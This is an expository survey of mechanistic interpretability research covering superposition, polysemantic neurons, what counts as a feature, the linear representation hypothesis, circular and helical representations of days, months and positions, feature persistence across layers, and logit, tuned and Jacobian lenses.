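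A dedicated dimension gives a lower loss than sharing when the features are always active (0.083 compared with 0.333), but sharing is better when they are active 10 percent of the time (0.003 compared with 0.031). The better choice also depends on importance. At p = 0.5, sharing is slightly better if the two features are equally important. If one has an importance of only 0.1, dropping it gives a loss of 0.010, while sharing gives a loss of 0.046 because it damages the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues found, both in their calculations and in trained models, that the best strategy switches abruptly as sparsity and importance vary. They call this a phase change.

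The compressed vector in this model has no privileged basis, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP block. To study neurons, "Toy Models of Superposition" describes a different model, with a ReLU on its hidden layer, trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing the absolute value of a feature x exactly takes two neurons, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can do this for only 20 features. When the features were always active, every neuron responded to one feature. When each feature was active 10 percent of the time, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 0.1 percent, all of them were highly polysemantic.

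At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature. Researchers had already seen something similar in language models, where many neurons seem to have one meaning at high activations but respond to other things at lower ones.

A model can represent only a limited number of features. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but features that are active together still interfere. Elhage and colleagues adapt a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Under this bound, for a given level of sparsity, the number of features the model can recover grows at most in proportion to the number of dimensions. The limit is higher when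 features are rarer.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons' activations equally, while the other raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the behaviour of neurons.

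Rotation is the obvious explanation for mixed coordinates in the residual stream, but it is less natural for MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the neurons' own axes matter by comparing the 50 neurons in a layer that best detected a compound term with the 50 best axes after a random change of basis. The neurons detected the term better. This suggests that features tend to line up with neurons, though imperfectly, so a random rotation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

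The training objective can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when no directions overlap. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for just one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

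This case differs from superposition. A later layer can determine which feature is active in the triangle, but not in the one-neuron model, where there is no other neuron to resolve the ambiguity.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites further evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when capacity is not scarce. It also argues that measures of polysemanticity can be confounded when a neuron's seemingly unrelated triggers share a word form, as the two senses of "bank" do.

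### The argument against neurons

The argument that superposition makes neurons poor units is that models represent more features than they have neurons and pack these features into overlapping directions, so single neurons are misleading. These three claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

The toy models can't support the premise that a language model has more features than neurons, because the experimenters chose how many features there were. Nobody has counted the features in a real language model. Gurnee and colleagues consider the premise evident from how much language models can recall. For example, GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it can probably recognise more people than that. Features for many compound phrases and facts would add to the total.

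This is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a feature. A model doesn't need a separate feature for living female footballers if it has one each for being alive, being female and playing football. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They argue that names are harder to build from parts, because most names are several tokens long and the model has to detect the exact sequence before it can supply facts about the person. Detecting the sequence requires a nonlinearity, not just a sum of token embeddings.

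Researchers choose the size of a learned dictionary before training it, so its size doesn't establish how many features the neurons represent. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 elements on the same 512 neurons.

Some direct evidence for overlapping directions comes from a real network, InceptionV1. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues traced its connections and found no dedicated car neuron in the next layer. The network spreads the car information over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggest that the mixing saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

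The best example from a language model is the phrase "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that respond to this phrase but mostly not to "social" or "security" in other word pairs. Each neuron also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any given token. Two pairs therefore can't be active together and cause the kind of interference that halved the readings in the triangle. Elhage and colleagues similarly found that, in toy models, features that never occur together tend to be the ones whose representations overlap.

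However, a representation that involves several neurons is not always in superposition. A probe for athletes might need several neurons because the model has one for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues can test for this by checking whether only one neuron activates per athlete, but they have no equally simple test for properties that combine several others, such as living female footballers.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" also looks for evidence of superposition in the weights. An idealised model of phrase detection predicts neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, and in Pythia this pattern is much more common in early layers. The paper infers that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the idealised model to link the weights to superposition.

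*Toy Models of Superposition* lists several other observations that fit the superposition hypothesis. Real networks often have both clean and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, as the toy models do. In InceptionV1, the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges detected in early layers. These observations make the hypothesis more credible, but they don't measure how much superposition a real model has. Elhage and colleagues expect the basic phenomenon to carry over to real networks but are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will.

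The evidence that individual neurons can mislead comes from real models and doesn't depend on superposition. Anyone who judged the "prime factors" neuron by either the original test or its strongest activations would have described it wrongly, whatever the cause of its mixed behaviour. Anyone who looked for Arabic script among the 512 neurons of the one-layer model would have missed it.

But these failures come from describing neurons one at a time. The three "social security" neurons are informative as a group, even though each is misleading alone. Context can also resolve the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues imagine neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The residual stream can already contain information about which kind of text it is, so later layers could work out which meaning applies, as could a researcher who knows the input. Polysemanticity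 therefore rules out a dictionary with one definition per neuron, but a set of neurons might still explain what a model does on a particular task.

The cause matters more for choosing a unit to replace the neuron. If features were just rotated relative to the neurons, a researcher could look for a new set of axes with no more directions than neurons. If features are in superposition, the researcher needs more directions than neurons and has to rely on sparsity to work out which are active. This is why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to find features.

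Finding the right directions still wouldn't remove the interference. In the triangle, anything that reads along A's direction is also connected to B and C, with a weight of −1/2 each, even if the model has no use for those connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such weights a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

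## What a feature is

A feature is a property of the input, or of the output to come, that the model represents in its activations. For example, a feature might be that the text is in French, or that the next word should be a verb. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some set, and calls the feature active on that set. If the vector has only one entry, that entry is the feature's strength.

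This leaves open what it takes for a model to represent a property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, says a satisfying formal definition of "feature" is elusive. Researchers use the word for at least four things: a property people can understand, a variable the model uses in computing, a direction in activation space, and an element of a learned dictionary.

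### How the four senses come apart

The model's variables can differ from the properties a person would name. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Few people would list the number 14 among the properties of a question about months.

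A model can also represent a variable along a curve instead of a single direction. To predict where lines of fixed-width text will break, Claude Haiku 3.5 tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that the model represents the possible counts as points on a curve that twists through six dimensions.

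Conversely, a direction doesn't have to represent anything. Averaging the directions for Monday and Tuesday gives another direction, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports a search for text that regularly puts the activation in that direction, which found none.

A dictionary's elements depend on how researchers trained it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally have no good element for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chats do. Many researchers call these elements "latents" to avoid confusing them with the model's own features.

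The lecture notes *An Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks* compare three definitions of a feature from "Toy Models of Superposition". The first counts any function of the input, which includes properties that the model never computes. The second counts only properties that people understand, which leaves out any that nobody has thought of. The third counts a property if a sufficiently large model would have a neuron dedicated to it. This definition ties features to what models learn, but nobody can check it directly for a given model.

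### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual account of how models represent features is the linear representation hypothesis. In its simplest form, it describes an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where each v is the fixed direction of a feature and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. This combines two claims. One is that properties add, so a text with two properties gets the sum of their vectors. The other is that strength is length, so a stronger property gives a longer vector in the same direction.

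Any vector is a sum of other vectors, so the formula alone is almost trivial. The hypothesis is substantive because it also requires a feature to contribute the same direction whatever else is in the text.

An experiment by Gupta and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B gives evidence for addition, although they designed it to answer a different question. They took tens of thousands of 16-token web page excerpts, each ending in a day of the week, and recorded the activation at the final token. The seven days formed a rough ring in one plane of activation space. Activations for the same day were widely scattered within this plane, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius.

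The researchers then made six copies of each excerpt, ending in the other six days. If the preceding text c and the day d simply add, the activation is

x(c, d) = u(c) + v(d)

and subtracting the average over the seven versions removes u(c) entirely. What remains should depend only on the day. After the subtraction, the spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23, and the activations formed seven clear clusters. Addition therefore holds approximately. Some of this comes from the architecture, because the residual stream starts as the embedding of the day's name and the blocks add to it. But the blocks' outputs could have depended on the combination of text and day much more than they did.

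To test the claim about length, the same team used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured one day. When the prompt was evenly divided, the activation stayed close to one day's direction, rather than falling halfway between the two, and moved towards the centre of the ring. Its distance from the centre was 21 to 27 percent smaller than for prompts that left no doubt about the day, while its angle from the nearest day hardly changed. The direction therefore indicated a day, and the length indicated how strongly the text favoured it. The experiment only measured activations, so it doesn't show that later layers use the length.

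Evidence of this kind supports the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers the weak form well supported and the strong form, that all features are linear, much more speculative. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

Storing features linearly doesn't guarantee that a linear function can recover them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng treat linear storage and linear recovery as separate claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, the vectors add perfectly, but the reading for each feature is wrong when two are active.

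### Readable and used

Researchers often look for a feature by training a linear probe on the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but not that the model uses it, because the probe isn't part of the model and later components may not read along the direction it finds.

Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds the vector (s, s), where s is the strength of some property, and every later component reads only the first coordinate. A probe on the second coordinate recovers s perfectly, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output.

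The time of day gives a similar result. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation for Tuesday slightly towards Monday, and "very late" shifts it towards Wednesday, which suggested that positions between the days might encode the hour. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift and then tested this idea by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to an activation while the model runs. On prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Adding a vector of the same length that pointed out of the plane, along the observed difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours. The hour can be read in both places, but only the direction outside the plane had much effect on the model's answer.

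The test that separates the two cases is to change an activation along the candidate direction, leave everything else alone, and check whether the output changes as the supposed meaning predicts. Comparing the result with a random direction of equal length rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have done the same. For a subspace with several dimensions, the replacement is

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h* − h)

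where h is the original activation, h* is the activation from another prompt, and the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. This swaps the part of h inside the subspace and keeps the rest.

Feucht and colleagues used this method to work out how Llama adds months. They trained R to find a subspace that carries the input month at the last token of the prompt. They then put the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" just before the MLP block in layer 18. The model answered December, as it should if the subspace holds the month. Such swaps worked more than 95 percent of the time. The success rate was about 80 percentage points lower for swaps made immediately after that block, which suggests that the block had already combined the month with the number.

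A trained subspace might work only on prompts like those used to find it, so it matters that the results carried over between tasks. Replacing the relevant part of an arithmetic prompt with the one from "six months after August" made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were 100 too high, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, and it never answered with a month. The intervention revealed a variable that a probe for months would have missed.

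### Days on a circle

The way models represent the days of the week is the standard challenge to the idea that every feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary elements with similar directions and examined what each group represented. In the open models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days or months form a circle in calendar order.

Some researchers call a feature irreducible if no change of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A place's location could split into latitude and longitude as two independent features, and a dog's breed could split into a separate feature for each breed, because an animal is normally described as only one. The coordinates of points on a full circle are never independent, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, whichever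 axes we choose.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They replaced an activation's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers to calendar questions almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answers only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so having them isn't enough to answer such questions reliably.

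They propose to replace each direction in the hypothesis with a small subspace:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each f is now a short vector, and each V is a matrix that places it in activation space. The subspaces of different features are nearly perpendicular. Features still combine by addition, but a feature no longer has to have just one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah regards addition and scaling as the important parts of the hypothesis, and thinks most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions.

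The circle of days may be less of a problem for the idea that features are single directions than it first appeared. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The stable regions also extend outwards from the centre like spokes, as one would expect if each day has its own direction and length represents only strength. Part of this pattern comes from the model's logits for the names of days, but some of it remains without them. Days are mutually exclusive, like dog breeds, so much of the case for a single two-dimensional feature depends on whether points between the days on the circle mean anything.

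The model also doesn't seem to add by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle at the token naming the day or month, but at the last token, where the model works out the answer, they found it reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. This is compatible with the earlier intervention, since the circle can supply the input day even if the model computes the sum elsewhere.

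A single direction can therefore represent each day, but not "day of the week" as a whole. The seven directions are also far from perpendicular, with roughly 44 to 60 degrees between neighbours, so listing them separately doesn't show that they share a plane.

### Position on a helix

GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of the 1,024 possible positions in its input, which it adds to the token's embedding. An engineer might have put these vectors on a line, so that a later position meant a longer vector. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that in GPT-2 small, three dimensions account for 90 percent of their variation, and that within these dimensions they form a helix. The same shape is clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models examined. On an ideal helix, position p has coordinates

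(r cos(ωp), r sin(ωp), cp)

so two coordinates go round and round while the third climbs steadily.

The lengths of the position vectors can't encode position the way they would if the vectors lay along a line. Gibson (2025) found that these lengths vary only moderately after the first 100 tokens, and suggested that this helps the model handle the rescaling before each block. Rescaling removes differences in overall size, so length is a poor way to store position.

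A set of directions can approximate the curve, although a single direction cannot. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, examined a sparse autoencoder trained on the first 128 positions of GPT-2 small's input. About 50 of its 24,576 elements respond to position, and most cover a range of neighbouring positions. Each can be described simply and accurately, for example as a range of token positions, but these descriptions leave out how the ranges fit together. They argue that an explanation must include that geometry as well. The proposed fix is to treat the curve as the feature and the elements as local approximations to it.

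### Curved families of directions

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude Haiku 3.5's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. A linear probe also predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). That result alone could wrongly suggest that the model represents the count along a single direction, with the activation moving farther along it for each character.

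Placing the counts along a line would make nearby counts hard to distinguish unless the largest counts had very long vectors. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise that keeps the vectors similar in length but different enough to tell apart.

The curve also makes comparison easier. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the current count i with the line width k. If both lay on lines, the dot product of the query and key would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both and doesn't peak when they are close. Suppose instead that each count has an angle on a circle, with a degrees per character, and the head rotates one set of vectors by b degrees. The dot product is then proportional to

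cos(a(k − i) − b)

which is largest when k − i equals b/a. The real curve is more complicated, but heads in Haiku use the same idea. They rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they attend to the previous line break when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate.

Interventions confirm that the model uses this subspace. Removing it substantially increases the loss only where the next token is a line break. Replacing the count within it, without altering other dimensions, changes whether the model predicts a line break after a given word.

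Ten dictionary elements cover the range of counts, and since two or three are active at a time, their combinations can reproduce the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore regard the discrete elements and the curve, which they call a feature manifold, as two descriptions of the same object. Researchers can find the elements without knowing what to look for, and the team's early attempts to work without them went badly. But if a single rotation of the curve explains all the interactions between elements, describing each one adds needless complexity, which the team calls a complexity tax.

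The hypothesis still constrains such curves. As Anthropic's update explains, if a vector's length represents the strength of a feature, then each point on the curve must keep its meaning as it is scaled towards zero. Each point therefore has its own ray from the origin, and moving to a point with a different meaning requires a change of angle.

A fitted curve may also hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares character counts in a base model with an idealised helix. The helix fits fairly well for counts from 20 to 150, with an R² of 0.69, but R² drops to 0.18 when the range extends to 300.

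### Properties that split without end

If every ray on a curve counts as a feature, the curve contains infinitely many. Ordinary properties can also produce a very large number of features. In the same Anthropic update, Olah notes that a dictionary of 13 million elements included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such places, this suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them extremely rare.

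A single direction could represent a coffee shop, unlike a helix, but the definition sets no limit on how finely features can be divided. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, a dictionary could have one element for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing.

One proposed repair is to prefer the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activations, rather than the sparsest one. A very specific element is then worth including only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than it adds. Given the claim about addition, one can also check whether the vector for a specific property, such as being a living female footballer, is just the sum of the vectors for more general ones. If it is, a separate feature adds nothing. This check helps in particular cases, but it depends on having chosen the more general features correctly.

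### Why directions and components do not match one to one

None of these definitions mentions which part of the network produces a feature. Because the residual stream is a sum, the strength read along a direction v is one too:

v · x = v · c₁ + v · c₂ + v · c₃ + …

where each c is what one component has added, counting the embedding as one of them. Several components can contribute to one direction, and one component's output can have a part along many directions.

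Several components can produce one feature, as with Haiku's character count. Five attention heads in the model's first layer each write along a roughly straight line, and only the sum of their outputs is the curve that represents the count, so studying one head alone wouldn't reveal it.

Neurons can work together in the same way. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that block. The model represents the sum as angles on several circles, each of which repeats after a fixed number, such as 2, 5 or 10. On the circle for 10, for example, 4 and 14 have the same angle. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group writes to the plane of one circle. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector at the correct angle for the sum. Setting all 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from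 95 to 24 percent.

Conversely, the attention heads that Kissane and colleagues found to have several jobs can write along several directions, and the single vector a neuron writes can overlap with the directions of many features. We therefore can't tell which properties the model represents from a complete list of its components, and even if we had a complete list of features, we would still have to find out which components compute them.

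## The residual stream as a changing set of features

The linear representation hypothesis describes the activations at a single point in the network. Applying it at every layer gives a rough picture of how a transformer computes. At each layer, the residual stream at a given token holds a set of active features, each with a strength. Attention heads and MLP neurons read some of these features, compute new ones from them and add the results to the stream, so the next layer starts with a slightly different set.

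*Collection of some mech interp knowledge about transformers*, a practitioner's summary of what most researchers in the field seem to believe, describes the residual stream as a set of features that changes from layer to layer. The set begins with features of the token on its own, such as the words it might be part of. Early layers add features that depend on the surrounding text, and each later layer does roughly one more step of computation.

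*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" as an example. At "Jordan", the stream holds a feature for the current token, and attention adds one for the previous token, "Michael". MLP blocks respond to the combination by adding facts about the man, including basketball and Chicago. This position has no access to the later words "plays the sport of", so the blocks add facts that may never be used. At "of", attention heads retrieve the relevant fact, basketball.

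If features have perpendicular directions, a feature persists unchanged through a layer when the attention and MLP blocks add nothing along its direction. The blocks can strengthen the feature by adding a positive amount along that direction or cancel it by adding a negative amount.

### One update counted in two ways

Suppose a layer has two attention heads and an MLP block, and f and g are perpendicular feature directions of length one. Head A writes 0.6f + 0.3g, head B writes 0.5f, and the MLP block writes −0.2f + 0.9g.

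| | Amount of f | Amount of g | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| MLP block | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Whole layer | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.50 |

The right-hand column describes the update by component. It shows that the MLP block wrote the largest vector, and it gives researchers three components to inspect or ablate. But the lengths don't show that both heads strengthen f or that the MLP block weakens it. The three lengths add up to 2.09, while the update's length is only 1.50, because the vectors point in different directions.

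The bottom row describes the same update by feature. A later head that reads along f receives 0.9 more than before, whichever components supplied it, so the next step of the computation depends on these totals. The totals do not show that the heads wrote 1.1 of f and the MLP block removed 0.2. They also do not show that head A contributes to both features, so that ablating it would directly lower f to 0.3 and g to 0.9.

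Even the full table doesn't predict the full result of that ablation, because removing head A could also change what the MLP block writes.

The feature description also assumes more than the component description, because a researcher has to choose f and g, whereas the architecture determines the three component vectors. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees would turn totals of 0.9 and 1.2 into 1.48 and −0.21, which makes the update look like one large change and one small one. The arithmetic is valid for either pair of axes, so we need other evidence that f and g are variables the model uses. If f and g overlap, as superposition implies, the totals also differ from what later components read. With a dot product of 0.3, reading along f gives 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.26.

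### Following features through GPT-2

If the picture is right, we should be able to follow individual features from layer to layer and see some persist while others appear or disappear. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024). They used 12 existing sparse autoencoders, one for the residual stream at the start of each layer, and each had a dictionary of 24,576 elements. The dictionaries had been trained separately, so nothing linked an element in one layer to an element in the next.

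To find links, they ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and compared each element's activations with those of every element in the next layer. They counted an element as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of at least one of those elements. They counted it as disappearing if it had no such match in the next layer, and as newly appearing if it had none in the previous layer.

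More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80 percent in the later layers. One feature that persisted responds to words about panic and has a close match in each of the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

These shares depend heavily on the threshold. An experimenter chose it by looking at pairs of elements with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, judging whether each pair meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold until it separated equivalent pairs from similar ones. An element for long number sequences in layer 8 has a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers in layer 9, which is below the threshold, so the pair doesn't count as a match. A feature that became slightly more specific at each layer could therefore be counted as a long series of disappearances and appearances.

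A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary has no element for it. It should then still be present in the error term, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Balcells and colleagues measured the error term along the directions of features that had disappeared and found no sign of them. Gaps in the dictionary are therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for the features they tested, which had no close successor by a second measure of similarity. But the information may survive, because a feature might have split into several narrower ones or merged into a broader one. The next dictionary would then rebuild it without leaving anything in the error term.

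Some of the new features look like logical combinations of old ones. To find them, the researchers used two measures that treat each element as either on or off. Necessity is how often the earlier element is on when the later one is, and sufficiency is how often the later element is on when the earlier one is. An element for Estonia in layer 2 has two earlier elements with a necessity of at least 0.999. One responds to places in the Baltic region and the other mostly to place names, especially Estonian ones. The Estonia element resembles an AND gate, which is on only when both of its inputs are. An element for the word "Life" resembles an OR gate, because it is almost always on when either of two earlier elements is. One of these responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other to terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

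Each measure tests only half of a gate's definition. High necessity shows that the Estonia element is rarely on without both predecessors, but a true AND gate would also be on whenever both are. Similarly, high sufficiency does not rule out that the "Life" element is sometimes on without either predecessor.

Correlation also can't show that one feature causes another, because both might respond separately to the same words. Balcells and colleagues checked a sample of pairs by setting the earlier element to zero and measuring the change in the later one. More similar pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. Removing one element at a time also underestimates its influence if another element would produce the same result alone. Their graph of connections is therefore better as a source of hypotheses about how GPT-2 computes features than as a description of that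 computation.

### How long do features last?

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched dictionary elements across layers without running any text through the model. They compared the weights of autoencoders from different layers of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and searched for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference. A language model then judged whether the descriptions of the two elements in each pair meant the same thing. When they started from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

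Before layer 10, almost none of the pairs had the same meaning. The reason may be differences between the early dictionaries rather than faster changes in the features. The average number of elements active at once varies greatly, from 141 in layer 2 to 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. When the researchers chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched elements approximated the next layer's activations much better.

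They also tested the pairing by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream before the layer, replaced each element with its match, and used the result as the stream after the layer. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But rebuilding the earlier activations without replacing any elements, and using them in place of the later ones, worked about as well. The test therefore shows that the stream changes little from one layer to the next, and gives less support to the particular pairs.

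In *Mechanistic Permutability*, every element must have exactly one partner. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and looks for the source of each feature. It compares the feature's direction with those in three other dictionaries, trained on the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the previous stream suggests that the feature was carried over. A match only in a block's output suggests that the block created the feature, and a match in both suggests that the block modified an existing one. Some features have no good match in any of the three dictionaries.

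In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the origins of many features in layers 0 to 5 were unclear. The mix of origins was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15, after which more and more features came from the previous layer's residual stream. After layer 18, fewer new features came from the MLP blocks. Removing a feature's best-matching predecessor switched the feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from its five best matches, so similarity between directions gives some information about causes.

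This trend is the opposite of the one in GPT-2, where turnover was highest in the later layers. The difference between the models may be real, but the tests also differed. Laptev and colleagues required only that the feature with the most similar direction be active on the same token, which is much easier to meet than a correlation of 0.95 across millions of tokens. Balcells and colleagues had tried comparing directions and found the early results unpromising. The evidence establishes that some features persist for several layers and others do not, but it doesn't yet give a reliable estimate of how many persist.

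Training one dictionary for all layers avoids the matching problem. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this, mainly with Pythia models, by treating the stream at each layer as a separate training example. Because the stream preserves what blocks write to it, they expected an element to switch on at some layer and stay on afterwards. Instead, an element was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could differ between tokens. The variance of an element's active layers was about a hundred times larger across many tokens than for a single token.

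That result is hard to reconcile with the simplest picture, in which the model writes a feature once and leaves it in place. It also suggests that the same feature can become active at an early layer for one token and a late layer for another. The method may partly explain the result, because only 32 elements can be active at a time, so a feature that is still present could drop out of the 32 strongest as others grow. Elements were active across more layers in larger models, where the stream also changes less from one layer to the next.

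### The same feature at different stages of training

Whether a feature has persisted also depends on what counts as the same feature. The test could be whether it responds to the same tokens or whether it points in the same direction, and a feature can pass one test and fail the other. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found that this happens during training. They trained separate autoencoders at seven stages in the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and matched elements by the correlation between their activations.

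About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. After 1,000 steps, less than 1 percent of the way through, these features already responded to nearly the same inputs as at the end, but their directions bore little resemblance to the final ones and kept changing for most of the remaining steps. The early stability in their responses is partly a result of how the researchers selected them, since a feature qualified only if its activations stayed similar from one stage to the next, but the selection did not require their directions to change.

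Long-lasting features also seemed to matter more. Removing all 51 of them from the smaller model raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Removing a similar number of comparably broad but shorter-lived features raised it by 0.57, and removing narrow ones had no effect. In the larger model, the increases were 0.52 for long-lasting features, 0.14 for broad but shorter-lived ones and 0.24 for narrow ones, so the gap between long-lasting and narrow features was much smaller. Almost all of the effect in the smaller model came from 19 of the long-lasting features that had no clear meaning, many of which respond to fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which had clearer descriptions, made no measurable difference.

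### Reading the stream as a prediction

In an older view, the stream is a draft of the model's answer, which each layer improves. This view comes from the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The method skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens often make sense as early guesses and approach the final prediction layer by layer.

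*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as often brittle. The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the network as at the end. The tuned lens instead learns a separate linear map plus a constant offset for each layer and applies it before the unembedding. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted the model's output more accurately and reliably than the logit lens.

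The refinement view and the changing-set picture are compatible, since guesses about the next token can be among the features in the stream. But the refinement view leaves out the features that aren't such guesses. For example, when the model adds "basketball" to the stream at "Jordan", it isn't predicting that the next word will be "basketball".

The Jacobian lens is an attempt to read such contents. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at Anthropic and tested it mainly on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the stream at one layer and token affects the final stream at that token and all later ones. To first order, a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes this effect. Averaging it over token positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix for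 each layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same or a later token. The lens multiplies the stream by J(ℓ), then applies the usual rescaling and unembedding. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens scores words by how much the current activation would, on average, push the model towards producing them, either next or later in the text.

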